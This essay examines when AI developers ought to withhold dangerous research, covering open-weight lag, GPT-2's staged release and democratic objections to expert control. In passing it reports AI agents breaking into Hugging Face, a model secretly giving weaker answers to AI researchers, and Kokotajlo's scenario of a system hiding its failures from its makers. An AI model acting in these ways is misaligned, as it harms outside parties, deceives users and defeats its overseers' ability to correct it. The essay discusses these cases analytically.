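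A policy based on marginal risk can miss cumulative risk, because each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose ten developers release models one after another, and each model raises an attacker's chance of success by one percentage point. Each developer can truthfully call its own marginal risk small, but together they have raised the attacker's chance from 1% to 11%. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, and reject the excuses that a publication adds only a little to the existing literature or that another group will soon publish the same thing.

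That question is useful to somebody who can set a rule for the field, but less useful to a group that controls only its own work. If nine developers will publish regardless of what the tenth does, the tenth can prevent at most one percentage point of the increase by not publishing, and may prevent none of it if the others soon match its model. It still has to estimate how long withholding its work would make a difference.

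### Whom to tell

Suppose a laboratory discovers a new method of attack. Defenders need 10 months to prepare once they hear of it. Hostile rivals will rediscover it after 4 months, and defenders will learn of it then if they have not already. The numbers are invented to illustrate what the laboratory can achieve by publishing, telling nobody, or telling only defenders. For each choice, the table gives the number of months in which attackers have the method and defenders are not ready.

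| What the laboratory does | Exposure if defenders need 10 months | Exposure if defenders need 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes at once | 10 months, starting now | 3 months, starting now |
| Tells nobody | 10 months, starting in month 4 | 3 months, starting in month 4 |
| Tells only defenders | 6 months, starting in month 4 | None |

The laboratory can shorten the period of danger by telling only defenders, who can then prepare during the four months before rivals catch up. If it tells nobody, the danger starts later but lasts just as long. If defenders need D months to prepare and rivals need R months to catch up, telling only defenders leaves D − R months of exposure, or none if D is smaller than R.

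Telling nobody can be worse than publishing. Suppose rivals rediscover the method in month 4 and use it for five months before anyone notices. Defenders then begin to prepare only in month 9 and finish in month 19, so the exposure lasts 15 months, compared with 10 if the method had been published.

Plain secrecy works better when no defence is possible. In this example, publishing such a method would leave 24 months of exposure over the next two years, and withholding it would leave 20, a gain of only four months. Telling defenders would not help, since they could not act on the knowledge. If Shevlane and Dafoe are right that many social weaknesses have no good remedy, the case for plain secrecy is strongest for those weaknesses.

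A laboratory that tells only defenders also has to prevent leaks. If a defender leaks the method after a month, the exposure rises from 6 months to 9. Telling fewer defenders makes a leak less likely, but those left out, who may be unknown to the laboratory, start preparing only when rivals have the method and so are exposed for the full 10 months.

Publication reaches defenders to whom nobody would have thought to give access. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that the systems that stopped one attack could stop millions more. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic named Papadatos called this overstated, because a criminal gang can change its tactics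 in a week and a hospital cannot. The same release can therefore help Hugging Face, which needed very little time to prepare, and endanger a hospital, which needs a great deal.

### How long a lead lasts

The four months in the example are close to some measurements of how quickly open-weight models catch up. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January on its general index of ability. Its October 2025 estimate was about three months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Raschka used a different index and found that the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out, and the leading American one, Amazon Ergo, was 175 days behind.

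The lag appears to be longer in cybersecurity. In July, AISI estimated it at four to seven months. Barry measured GLM-5.3 on different tests in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI in October, so his higher figure doesn't show that the gap has grown.

If defenders need ten months to prepare, a four-month lag leaves them exposed for six months and a seven-month lag for three. If they need three months, either lag is long enough, but a lag of 64 days would leave them exposed for about a month. AISI also treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards. It tested only cyber abilities and warns against drawing conclusions about others.

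*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) treats the progress of open-weight models as a reason to stop arguing about restrictions on Mythos. That goes too far if defenders can do useful work in four to seven months, as Mozilla did in one month, though a restriction does little good if defenders don't use the time.

The figures could be too low for this purpose because they run from the public release of a closed model to the release of an open one. A developer has its model before releasing it, as Raschka notes, and can let defenders use it then. The figures could also be too high, because attackers don't have to wait for an open-weight model if they can steal a closed one or get around its safeguards. The lag also depends partly on secrecy, since open developers would presumably catch up sooner if their closed rivals published all their methods.

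A more serious problem is that all these studies compare models, while the example was about an idea. A developer needs computing power, data and months of work to build a model, even when it knows how. An idea can spread much faster, but it can also stay hidden for years if few others are able to come up with it. The open-weight lag is therefore weak evidence of how long a laboratory could keep a paper secret.

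An episode in November 2026 gives some evidence about withholding ideas. According to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), Anthropic had found a new way to attack lattice-based encryption, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. Anthropic showed drafts to outside cryptographers and the American government, and published the work on 30 November. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, describes two weeks of rumours before publication, including false claims that somebody had broken RSA, an older method widely used on the internet.

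News that something had happened therefore got out within weeks. The attack turned out to have no practical use, so no one was in danger, but if it had been practical, rivals might have started searching for it at that point. We can't judge from one case how often this happens, but there may soon be others. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report a statement by American security agencies that several AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect encryption in current use but pose no immediate and widespread threat.

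### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI tried to gain time in this way in February 2019. It had trained several versions of GPT-2, a language model that could write plausible paragraphs, and feared that people would use the largest ones to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. It released a smaller version first and larger ones over the following months. OpenAI called this staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a term from computer security.

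Critics of withholding also borrowed arguments from computer security. Richard Socher, the chief scientist of the software company Salesforce, at first objected that such models were not dangerous. When his team published one in full, he said that they were dangerous and that researchers needed access to guard against misuse. The makers of Grover argued that malicious people could easily build their own model anyway. Even so, for several months they gave the larger models' weights only to researchers who wrote to ask for them, though they published their code at once.

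Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, replicated GPT-2 and published their version while OpenAI was still withholding its largest version. They wanted to show that a malicious person could do the same and that a partial release was therefore futile. Gokaslan told Shevlane and Dafoe that researchers who find a software flaw often wait only about a month before publishing it. OpenAI released its largest version in November, nine months after it first announced GPT-2.

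The students showed that one company's delay could not keep such a model from the public for long. The delay could still have been useful, since two graduate students in computer science are more capable than many of the people who might want to produce fake reviews. The comparison with software flaws is also weaker than Gokaslan supposed. Programmers can often fix a flaw within a month, but no similar fix was coming for readers of fake news. OpenAI had no obvious way to decide how long the delay should last, because there was no definite group of defenders who would be ready by a certain date.

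Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, examines the episode using 42 interviews with members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021, along with blog posts and other public material. He argues that staged release depends on coordination, because a developer that releases its model slowly needs others not to release an equivalent quickly. The field's customs made this coordination harder. Scientists treated a trained model as part of a published experiment and were expected to share it so that others could check the work. He writes that AI systems travelled the world with a kind of "diplomatic immunity".

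Shevlane found that efforts to change how researchers share their work had some minor successes but made slow progress overall. OpenAI let outsiders use GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, through an online platform. This approach relied less on other researchers' restraint, because few of them could afford to train a model of that size.

Staged release has since returned in a much shorter form. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (August 2026) reported that the Chinese company Z.ai would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because it is good at finding and exploiting security flaws, while letting selected security partners use the model. This is closer than the GPT-2 release to telling only defenders, but if defenders needed three months, they would still be exposed for about eleven weeks.

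### What secrecy does to the people who keep it

Secrecy may also make the people who keep it worse at their work. The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, whom Bostrom quoted on insiders and their secrets, argued this in a 1989 essay on military technology, *The Weapon of Openness*. He claimed that a country that develops such technology openly will do better in the long run than a secretive rival.

A secret project loses the help of outsiders who could point out its mistakes. Kantrowitz thought secrecy also changes how insiders settle their disputes. An engineer who believes a design is wrong can't call on independent experts to support her, so whoever has more influence tends to win. Managers avoid changes of course that would embarrass them. Since nobody outside can see the waste and delay, managers have less reason to fix them, and bad habits pass from one secret project to the next.

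Kantrowitz accepted that secrecy can work for a short time, because people who come to a secret wartime project from open laboratories bring their habits of criticism with them, and the emergency discourages them from abusing secrecy for their own advancement. He thought the benefits come early and are easy to see, while the harm builds up slowly and unnoticed. An organisation could therefore keep its secrets long after they had stopped being useful.

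Kantrowitz gave few examples to support his claim that secret organisations get steadily worse, and his critics reasonably doubt that the damage from secrecy must keep growing. The American National Security Agency did secret technical work from the 1950s to the 1980s without an obvious decline. If the damage stays roughly constant, large enough benefits can justify secrecy indefinitely. The agency's record is also weak evidence, because bigger budgets could have hidden a decline, and an agency that keeps its failures secret will look better than it is. But it was up to Kantrowitz to establish his claim, and he did not.

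The other reply is that a project can disclose its work selectively, to outsiders who are likely to find mistakes and unlikely to misuse it. Anthropic did this when it sent its encryption results to independent cryptographers, who concluded that the results posed no practical threat to the standards in use. But a small group of reviewers may miss what a larger public would notice, and a developer that chooses its own reviewers can choose lenient ones. Anthropic did not treat private review as enough, and said in a statement in Mediafax's *AI-ul Anthropic a descoperit o metodă de atac asupra criptării viitorului* that it was publishing the papers so that others could test the work and find its limits.

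Mistakes about the danger itself are especially important to catch. If a laboratory wrongly decides that a harmless method is dangerous and tells nobody, nobody can correct the mistake, and the world loses the method's benefits while the laboratory keeps quiet. Selective disclosure makes such a mistake easier to catch. It also gives the laboratory a reason to set a publication date, because once defenders have finished preparing, secrecy no longer helps them but still keeps outsiders from checking the work.

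## Why is restricting AI knowledge to a few experts called undemocratic?

Critics may call a restriction undemocratic even when it works as intended, keeping attackers away from a dangerous method while defenders prepare. They have at least four complaints. Citizens cannot judge a decision if they cannot see the reasons for it. The few people who hold important knowledge gain power over everyone else. People whom the decision may hurt had no say in it. And the experts who made the decision appointed themselves.

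These complaints need different remedies. A company that published its reasons would still keep its power. If it instead released a dangerous model, it would give up some power but would still have made the decision alone.

### Hidden reasons

Suppose a company announces that it won't release a model because tests showed it to be dangerous, but keeps the tests secret. Voters and journalists can't tell whether the company judged well, made a mistake or wanted to keep the model from competitors. They can't suggest a better compromise because they don't know what the company weighed. According to *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, several kinds of democratic theory treat public contestation as a check on "error, exclusion, and hegemony". Reviewers who see the tests in private can find errors, but they are less likely to notice that the company overlooked some of the people affected,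 such as those who run small hospitals, or mistook its own priorities for everyone's.

People also can't object to a restriction they don't know exists. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it secretly weakened the model's answers to users it detected doing research on language models. Andrew Ng (2026), in *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, reports that after an outcry the company agreed to tell users when it did this. It still refused to let the model's newest abilities help AI researchers.

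Defenders of secrecy can reply that voters control many things they never see, such as police investigations and military plans, through elected representatives or inspectors who check them on the public's behalf. The charge that secrecy is undemocratic is therefore strongest when nobody outside the company knows the reasons for it, or even that something is being kept secret. *Language Models as a Challenge for Business Ethics* (2026) lists several ways to open decisions to scrutiny, including public reporting, access for regulators and controlled access for researchers. A company could adopt all of them without letting anyone download a model. The charge therefore supports openness about reasons, but gives little support to publishing weights or methods.

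### Exclusive knowledge and power

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, gave an early version of the argument about power in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was criticising a white paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable models and suggested that governments might license their development.

Howard argued that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as a manufacturer can't guarantee that of a pen. Regulators who insist on safety will therefore let a few companies hold full models and leave everyone else with a limited service such as ChatGPT. But people with the full model can study its weights, alter it and use it to build better models, so their advantage grows. Others will try to steal a copy or get jobs in the companies and agencies that control one. Howard feared a society of "haves"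 and "have-nots" in which a few groups became more powerful than any state. He preferred to regulate dangerous uses of AI and require their disclosure.

He called a board that licensed such models "undemocratic", but this is doubtful because legislatures set up boards of unelected officials to license medicines, and can change their powers or abolish them. His claims that restriction won't stop misuse and that it will concentrate power in a few companies are also in tension. If stolen weights spread as easily as he expected, those companies won't keep their power for long. If companies can keep their weights safe, power stays concentrated, but criminals don't get the weights. His two fears are most consistent with each other if only rich or ruthless thieves can steal the weights.

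Cost concentrates power even without licences. Howard put the cost of training GPT-4 at around $100 million. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, says that by July 2026 a new version of a frontier model cost billions. He accepts that AI could help people attack computer networks or develop biological weapons, and he doesn't ask for openness regardless of the risks. He objects to a few private companies deciding who may work on the most capable models and which research they may pursue. The decision to secretly weaken Fable 5 troubled him less than the fact that Anthropic's people "assumed the decision was theirs to make".

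Konwinski proposes a research commons, an institution funded by public and charitable money in which scientists from universities and companies would share computing power and access to the best models. He concedes that its budget could not match those of the largest laboratories. The commons would let many more researchers examine dangerous models, but somebody would still have to choose whom to admit.

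Ng is concerned with the power to cut people off from AI models. Shortly after the release of Fable 5, the American government required a licence for any foreign national to use it, and Anthropic disabled the model for everybody. Ng expects other countries to invest in open models as a result. These countries want models that cannot be withdrawn after release, although this permanence worries people who fear misuse.

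Dissidents have a further reason not to depend on a company. Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation describes their position in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy, November 2026). An activist who plans a protest with ChatGPT or Claude sends her plans to a company's servers. Her government can demand them from the company, and spies or rogue employees can steal them. She may also lack a bank card that the company accepts. If she runs an open-weight model on her own laptop, her questions stay there. Gladstein's foundation has given AI assistants to dozens of activists, and he has seen activists use AI to build apps for the families of political prisoners and ways to communicate when the internet goes down.

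Gladstein admits that the models people can run on a phone are too weak for the assistants activists need. The police can also seize a laptop or infect it with spyware, and a government can download the same model and run it on far more computers. Open weights free activists from depending on an AI company, which is a real gain, but they may do little to change the balance of power between activists and the state. Activists also don't need every capability an attacker needs. A model can help organise a protest without being able to hack into a power station, so Gladstein's case is stronger for capable models in general than for the few that are exceptionally good at hacking.

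### A say for the people at risk

If a factory wants to store explosives beside a school, the parents expect a say. *The Right to AI* (2025) claims that every individual and community AI affects has a right to take part in decisions. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) use as a warning the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, whose damage spread through the Gulf of Mexico. They attribute the spill largely to BP's cost-cutting decisions, and they expect AI companies under pressure from competitors to make rash decisions too.

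People can have a say in a decision and still have very little power over it. *The Right to AI* draws on Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder of participation, which Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) also describe in *Beyond Participatory AI*. At the bottom, officials educate or manipulate people into supporting a decision. Further up, they consult people but remain free to ignore the answers. At the top, citizens share the power to decide or hold all of it. A laboratory that invites comments on its release policy and then does what it had planned is somewhere in the middle. Maas and Moreno Inglés add that people with real control could refuse to have a system developed at all, an option that participants are often not given.

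It is hard to say who should take part in deciding what knowledge to restrict. A new way of breaking into computers could hurt or help almost anyone who relies on one, which includes most of the world, and no institution lets all those people vote together. They can't each have a veto, because one objector could then block every paper. They can only have a right to share in a collective decision, perhaps through representatives, and they will sometimes lose. Even that would leave out a Kenyan hospital that depends on a choice made in California or Washington.

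### Experts who chose themselves

The public did not elect the people who run AI companies and cannot dismiss them. In an interview with Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety, Elizabeth Seger called it an open question whether important decisions about AI should rest with "a few unelected tech leaders of major companies".

Executives can answer that these decisions require technical knowledge, which they and their staff have. In an essay published by Publix, the philosopher Annette Zimmermann replies that good collective decisions also require other kinds of knowledge, and that companies present political choices as purely technical ones. An engineer can estimate how much a paper would raise the risk of a power cut, but how large a risk people should accept in return for faster medical research is not an engineering question. Even an expert who answered both questions well would need some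 other justification for having the right to decide. David Estlund calls inferring that right from expertise the expert/boss fallacy.

Howard quotes a comparison by Marietje Schaake of Stanford University. She imagines the head of the bank JPMorgan telling Congress that finance is too complicated for lawmakers, so banks should write their own rules on money laundering. She says Congress would laugh him out of the room.

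A public authority appoints judges under rules that limit them, but nobody has given AI executives comparable authority over decisions that endanger other people. This is a stronger objection than the fact that nobody elected the executives, since many countries don't elect their judges either.

Replacing the experts with volunteers from the public would not solve the problem. Seger and colleagues note that people who join public consultations have usually selected themselves too, so they have only a weak claim to speak for everyone. They see more promise in assemblies whose members are chosen by lottery to resemble the population. These members hear from experts before making recommendations. Meta has tried such assemblies in several countries.

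### From catastrophic risk to openness

People who fear a catastrophe often favour secrecy. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, reasoned from the same fear to more openness in AI Futures' *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, he means a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He argues as follows:

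1. There is a good chance that somebody will build AGI before 2030, and the company will probably keep it secret for months. Kokotajlo guessed that companies already took three to nine months to announce a new ability. With AGI they would want to wait longer, for fear of public anger, faster rivals or an order to stop.
2. During those months the company would use AGI to automate its research and build still more powerful systems, with fewer people involved than in earlier secret projects.
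3. A few dozen people would check whether the systems were trustworthy. An equally small group of executives and government officials would decide which warnings to act on, and would admit few outside experts because any of them might leak.
4. Working in a hurry, these people would probably miss a serious failure. The worst kind is one in which the system tries to stop its makers from noticing that anything is wrong.
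5. If the systems did work as intended, the same small group would have unprecedented power. Its members could use it to take over the government, or simply to avoid a trial for reckless decisions they had made earlier.

Kokotajlo once shared Bostrom's worry that openness would intensify the race between developers. He changed his mind because he came to believe that rivals would race as hard as they could anyway, and that the Chinese government would find out what was happening even if the American public did not. The Soviet Union found out about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, even though the project was kept secret from Congress.

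He wants companies to tell the public what their best internal systems can do, and to publish a safety case, a document that explains why they believe they are not endangering people. He thinks employees should be able to criticise it in public without asking permission, and at least ten thousand outside researchers should have monitored access to the models a company uses internally. The weights would stay secret so that terrorists could not get them.

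Kokotajlo expects these measures to bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem. If 50 insiders were checking the work, 10,000 outsiders would be 200 times as many people, though many would repeat one another's work. He admits that dangerous people would also learn some things sooner, but thinks project leaders exaggerate this harm, since foreign governments will have spies. This argument is less convincing for a small company or a criminal gang, which may have no spies and could learn that something is possible from an announcement.

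It is also uncertain whether having few checkers would lead to an undetected failure. He calls such a failure the most likely outcome, but in his own rough estimates, the five kinds of failure he defines add up to only 45%, and two categories he doesn't define account for another 50%. Even a much smaller chance of losing control of the world's most powerful systems would justify a good deal more checking.

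Kokotajlo concedes that disclosure would leave the decisions with the same small group, although more people could influence the discussion. A commenter on the forum version of *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* objects that this spreads no power at all, because whoever sets the goals of an extremely powerful AI holds the power. The commenter argues that the president would take that power from the developers if they told him, and that no procedure for consulting humanity would combine everyone's wishes faithfully. The commenter is right that knowing about a decision is different from controlling it, but asks too much of a procedure. Elections also combine people's wishes badly, yet they let voters remove a government. People who know about a project can protest, sue or vote against the politicians who support it.

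### Access without a vote

Critics of secrecy often recommend releasing models, and companies often say they are democratising AI when they do this. Seger and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "democratising AI".

| What people want to democratise | Meaning | What releasing a model's weights does |
|---|---|---|
| Use | More people can use AI | Widens use among people with suitable computers |
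| Development | More people can help design and build AI | Lets outsiders study and alter the model |
| Profits | AI companies' gains reach more people | May help new competitors, but redistributes nothing directly |
| Governance | More people influence decisions about AI | Gives nobody a vote on the release |

Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's chief executive, said the company had made Stable Diffusion open because it trusted the community more than "a centralized, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world." Seger, in *What Do We Mean When We Talk About “AI Democratization”?*, finds this ironic, because one company had decided for everybody that the model should be freely available. People whose faces later appeared in fake sexual images could use the image generator too, but they had no say in whether Stability AI should release it.

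Wider access to a dangerous thing is not obviously democratic. In the 1950s, American parents could buy their children a toy laboratory that contained uranium. In *What's Democratic About 'Democratizing AI'?*, Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues remark that we are now grateful for the rules against this. They see democracy as essentially a fair, free and equal way of making collective decisions, and voters often use it to restrict things, such as medicines or fast driving. A society can also share a tool's benefits without sharing the tool. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI system that discovers drugs but could equally discover poisons. A few approved researchers could use it, and everyone could have the medicines.

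AI researchers often write about "democratising" a technology without explaining what they mean. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) found that 59% of the papers it examined that used the term did not state how this would happen, and 75% did not state the goal. Researchers who did state a goal mainly wanted to increase access and use.

Wider use of AI can still help people govern it. Seger told Filan that her parents began sending her questions about AI after ChatGPT appeared, and she thought this familiarity was valuable for democratic decisions. But OpenAI offered ChatGPT as a service and kept the weights, so a company can make the public more familiar with AI without irreversibly releasing the weights.

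Seger and colleagues conclude that governance should take precedence over the other three. If a fair democratic process would restrict a model, restricting it is the democratic choice. This does little for Gladstein's activist in a dictatorship, who has no vote on whether she may use an open model. Majorities can also deny a minority something it needs, though Seger and colleagues count constitutional protection for individuals and minorities among democratic processes.

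### Publishing without permission

Suppose ten researchers discover a method that would let a fairly unskilled attacker shut down a hospital's computers. Patients could be hurt whether the researchers publish the method or keep it secret, and the researchers make that choice without asking the patients. A critic who calls keeping the method secret undemocratic because the patients had no say should object to publishing it for the same reason.

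The researchers may reply that people don't need permission to speak or to keep quiet. But the case for letting individuals decide is weaker when either choice could get other people killed.

When researchers publish a dangerous method, people can protest and demand better rules for the next publication, whereas a secret may never be discovered. However, a parliament can order researchers to disclose a secret but can't make a published paper secret again. If parliament needs a year to settle its policy on such methods, researchers who wait leave it free to choose between secrecy and publication. But waiting is risky, because an attacker may find the method during that year, and a company with a powerful secret can use its profits to influence the policy.

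Temporarily withholding a single dangerous method leaves the public more choice than publishing it does, provided the public or its representatives know there is something to decide. Otherwise, the researchers have made the decision for them.

### Commercial interests

Companies can gain from both restriction and openness. Ng thinks Anthropic used safety arguments to hold back possible competitors, and compares its terms to Google forbidding people to use its search engine for research on rival search engines. He also quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who mocked Anthropic's warnings as marketing: "We will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million." Altman competes with Anthropic, so he had his own reason to belittle its warnings. Licences can protect established companies from newcomers, and Howard pointed out that many of the white paper's authors had connections to OpenAI and Google.

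Companies can also profit from openness. Nvidia makes chips that run AI models, including open ones, and its head, Jensen Huang, promoted a letter supporting open weights that more than 150 companies signed in 2026. Seger told Filan that she and her colleagues wrote their paper partly to push back against companies that used "democratising AI" to mean little more than "use our product". One of those colleagues, Allan Dafoe, worked at Google DeepMind.

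Companies' financial interests make it unwise to rely on their opinions of what democracy requires, especially when those opinions match their business plans. An argument can still be sound even if the person making it would profit.

### Himmelreich's case against participation

In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Johannes Himmelreich (2022) opposes letting many more people take part in decisions about AI, which is the obvious remedy if neither secrecy nor release gives the public a say. He argues that such broad participation overlaps with existing institutions, uses so many resources that it leads to injustice, and creates its own moral blind spots. He also thinks it is the wrong kind of response to the injustices that lead people to demand it.

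Himmelreich's remaining objection is that AI does not need this kind of legitimation. As Maas and Moreno Inglés reconstruct his argument, participation takes time and money and may produce worse decisions, so it needs a justification. It could be justified if AI coerced people, had pervasive effects on their lives or drew them into systems of cooperation. Himmelreich denies all three. In his view, AI is coercive only in areas that were already coercive, such as the courts. He also holds that its pervasive effects come from the society around it, and that it neither creates nor extends systems of cooperation.

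Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people can no longer opt out of AI, because medicine, finance and the law depend on it, and that nobody can neatly separate the effects of a technology from those of the society that uses it. They accept that participation is expensive and want representative groups to take part instead of everybody. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, go further and call eight common sceptical arguments plausible misconceptions.

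Himmelreich's objection about legitimacy is harder to sustain for dangerous research, because a published method of attack can endanger people who have never used AI and cannot avoid the risk, even though it coerces nobody by itself. That seems as good a reason for public control as the ones he considers. His worry about the resources public control would take still applies in full. If 1,000 sensitive papers a year each went to an assembly of 50 citizens for two days, the citizens would spend a total of 100,000 days a year on them. They would also have to learn the secrets they were judging, and some would probably reveal them.

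*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* shares the concern about the resources that mass deliberation needs, and proposes indirect democratic oversight. It allows that AI might make it easier for large numbers of people to deliberate. Himmelreich's alternative is to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. For dangerous AI research, that could mean an agency that reviews papers under a law passed by an elected parliament, with parliament able to question and replace the agency's officials. The agency would still have to employ experts, and parliament would have to decide how much to leave to their judgement.

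## Does knowing more give experts the right to decide?

A parliament that creates an agency to review dangerous AI research has to decide how much to leave to the agency's experts. Someone who would leave them everything could be making a claim about efficiency, that experts would decide better, so fewer people would get hurt or more would benefit. Or they could be making a moral claim, that experts have a right to decide and everyone else ought to accept what they say.

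Evidence could support or undermine the claim that specialists are better at judging which papers are dangerous. Suppose a panel of specialists and a panel of ordinary citizens read the same 100 papers before publication and predicted which would do harm. If, ten years later, the specialists turned out to have identified most of the harmful papers and the citizens only half, that would be good evidence for the claim. The citizens could accept this result and still ask why the specialists' decisions should bind them.

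### Estlund's three steps

Epistocracy is rule by those who know best. The philosopher David Estlund introduced the word, and his *Democratic Authority* (2007) contains the best-known argument against the idea. He breaks the case for epistocracy into three steps:

1. Some answers to political questions are better than others.
2. Some people know the better answers more often than other people do.
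3. Those people should therefore have authority over the rest.

Applied to AI, the argument might be that publishing a certain method would be a mistake, that a few security researchers are most likely to recognize this, and that they should therefore decide whether anyone may publish it.

Estlund accepts the first step, that there is truth in politics. He means only that if discrimination against women is unjust, for example, then it is true that it is unjust. Critics of AI companies need this step too, because if no decision about publication were better than any other, a company could never make a bad one.

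Estlund accepts the second step because everybody believes it, at least about the people whose political judgement they think is terrible. Someone might object that a large public knows more than any expert. In 1785 Condorcet proved that if voters judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority of a large enough group will almost certainly be right. With 10,000 voters who are each right 51% of the time, the chance of a correct majority is about 98%. With 1,000 it is only about 73%, although Estlund calls a correct majority almost certain at that size.

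He does not rely on the theorem, because voters can easily do worse than a coin flip. People who share a prejudice tend to make the same mistake, and adding more of them doesn't help. If each of the 10,000 voters were right only 49% of the time, the majority would be right about 2% of the time.

Estlund rejects the third step, which he calls the expert/boss fallacy. He replies to the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so political authority needs some other basis, and Estlund denies that knowledge alone is enough.

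The argument lacks a premise connecting knowledge with the right to rule. In a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan at Cato Unbound, Estlund considered the obvious one, that whoever knows best may make laws and enforce them. On that premise, Catholics would have a right to rule if Catholicism were true, and if they were powerful enough, they would only have to satisfy themselves that it was. Estlund pointed out that this reasoning is no better when "economists" replaces "Catholics", and his point also applies to AI researchers.

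### Who has to accept the justification

Estlund instead proposes that nobody has authority over others without a justification that all qualified points of view could accept. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (Estlund, 2009), he explains that knowing better can't justify coercing someone, partly because that person might not believe you know better.

Estlund includes the word "qualified" because almost nothing is acceptable to everyone. If a justification had to satisfy all people, a Nazi could defeat it by objecting to equality. Estlund therefore gives no weight to objections from people who are crazy or vicious, or who want to dominate others. But a view can be qualified without being true. Even if the pope had direct knowledge of God's will, he could not use Catholic doctrine to justify coercing atheists, because an atheist can be wrong about God without being crazy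 or vicious.

Estlund does not say exactly which views qualify, but he argues that hardly any claim that one group of citizens is wiser than another would pass. A group that knows more may also have a hidden bias that outweighs its knowledge, and a reasonable person could worry about this without being able to prove it. The worry is easy to understand in AI, where many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that sell them.

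Estlund thinks we want a procedure that is not only fair but also tends to get things right. If fairness were the only point of democracy, we could replace elections with coin flips, which give everybody the same influence, namely none. He compares democracy to trial by jury. Juries make mistakes, but the evidence and cross-examination make them much better than chance. A jailer who privately believes that a prisoner is innocent still may not let him out after a proper trial. Similarly, a mistaken law can bind people, within limits, if it comes from a procedure that does better than chance and is acceptable to all qualified points of view.

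If a parliament bans the publication of a dangerous method after an open debate, a researcher may be obliged to obey even if she is right that the ban is foolish. A self-appointed committee of scientists cannot oblige anyone to obey its ban, even if the ban is entirely correct, though anyone who cares about the danger has good reason to take its advice.

### Caplan, Brennan and Lippert-Rasmussen

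Caplan was not persuaded by Estlund, and replied in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* that "because I know best" sounds like a better reason to rule than "because there are more of us". He considered the average American's economic opinions at least moderately crazy and vicious, and asked how wrong a majority could be before Estlund disqualified it. If Estlund answered that popular views are reasonable because they are popular, he would be assuming the democracy he set out to defend.

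Estlund would disqualify a racist majority however large it was, because he does not define reasonable views by their popularity. But Caplan is right that it is hard to check who qualifies without a list of the qualified views. This problem matters less for AI than for economics, because some of the people who object to leaving AI knowledge to a few experts, including Howard, Ng and Konwinski, are AI experts themselves. They would presumably pass even a strict test of who counts as reasonable.

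The philosopher Jason Brennan tries to avoid the fallacy. *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (Brennan, 2011) describes three juries. One ignores the evidence, another relies on conspiracy theories, and the third convicts a man because he is Muslim. Brennan argues that none of these verdicts would bind the defendant, even if correct. He infers a competence principle, under which it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property by force, or to change their prospects significantly, through an incompetent or morally unreasonable decision. He applies this to police officers, ministers and central bankers, and then to voters, whom he would require to pass an exam.

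His claim, which he calls the anti-authority tenet, is that incompetent people should not be bosses, not that experts should be. Caplan wrote in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* that this was clearer and more convincing than his own answer to Estlund.

Brennan accepts, for the sake of argument, that a voting exam would fail Estlund's requirement, since reasonable people would disagree about what it should test. He replies that the voting age fails it too. Some 17-year-olds understand politics better than some adults, yet few people think excluding these teenagers is a terrible injustice. He argues that an exam would be about as unjust as the voting age, while letting incompetent people vote is about as unjust as enforcing the verdicts of bad juries. He admits that the party in power might rig the exam and that nobody knows whether it would produce better results, so he suggests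 that one American state try it first.

His principle is a serious objection to a ban on AI research passed by legislators who don't understand what they are banning. A researcher who lost her work through such a ban could complain much as the defendant does. But legislators can become more competent by hearing evidence and taking advice, without losing their vote. A court can also question twelve jurors fairly cheaply, whereas an exam for millions of voters would be expensive, and anyone who gained control of it would benefit greatly.

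The principle also applies to experts. A company's specialists who decide on a release partly by how much it will earn are a little like jurors who get paid for a conviction. Disqualifying people also has a different effect in a small field. A voter exam might leave millions of people eligible, but excluding everyone who can't follow a technical paper on frontier models might leave only a few hundred. Somebody has to decide whether the paper is published, and if nobody else may do it, those few hundred are in charge after all and still need an answer to Estlund's question.

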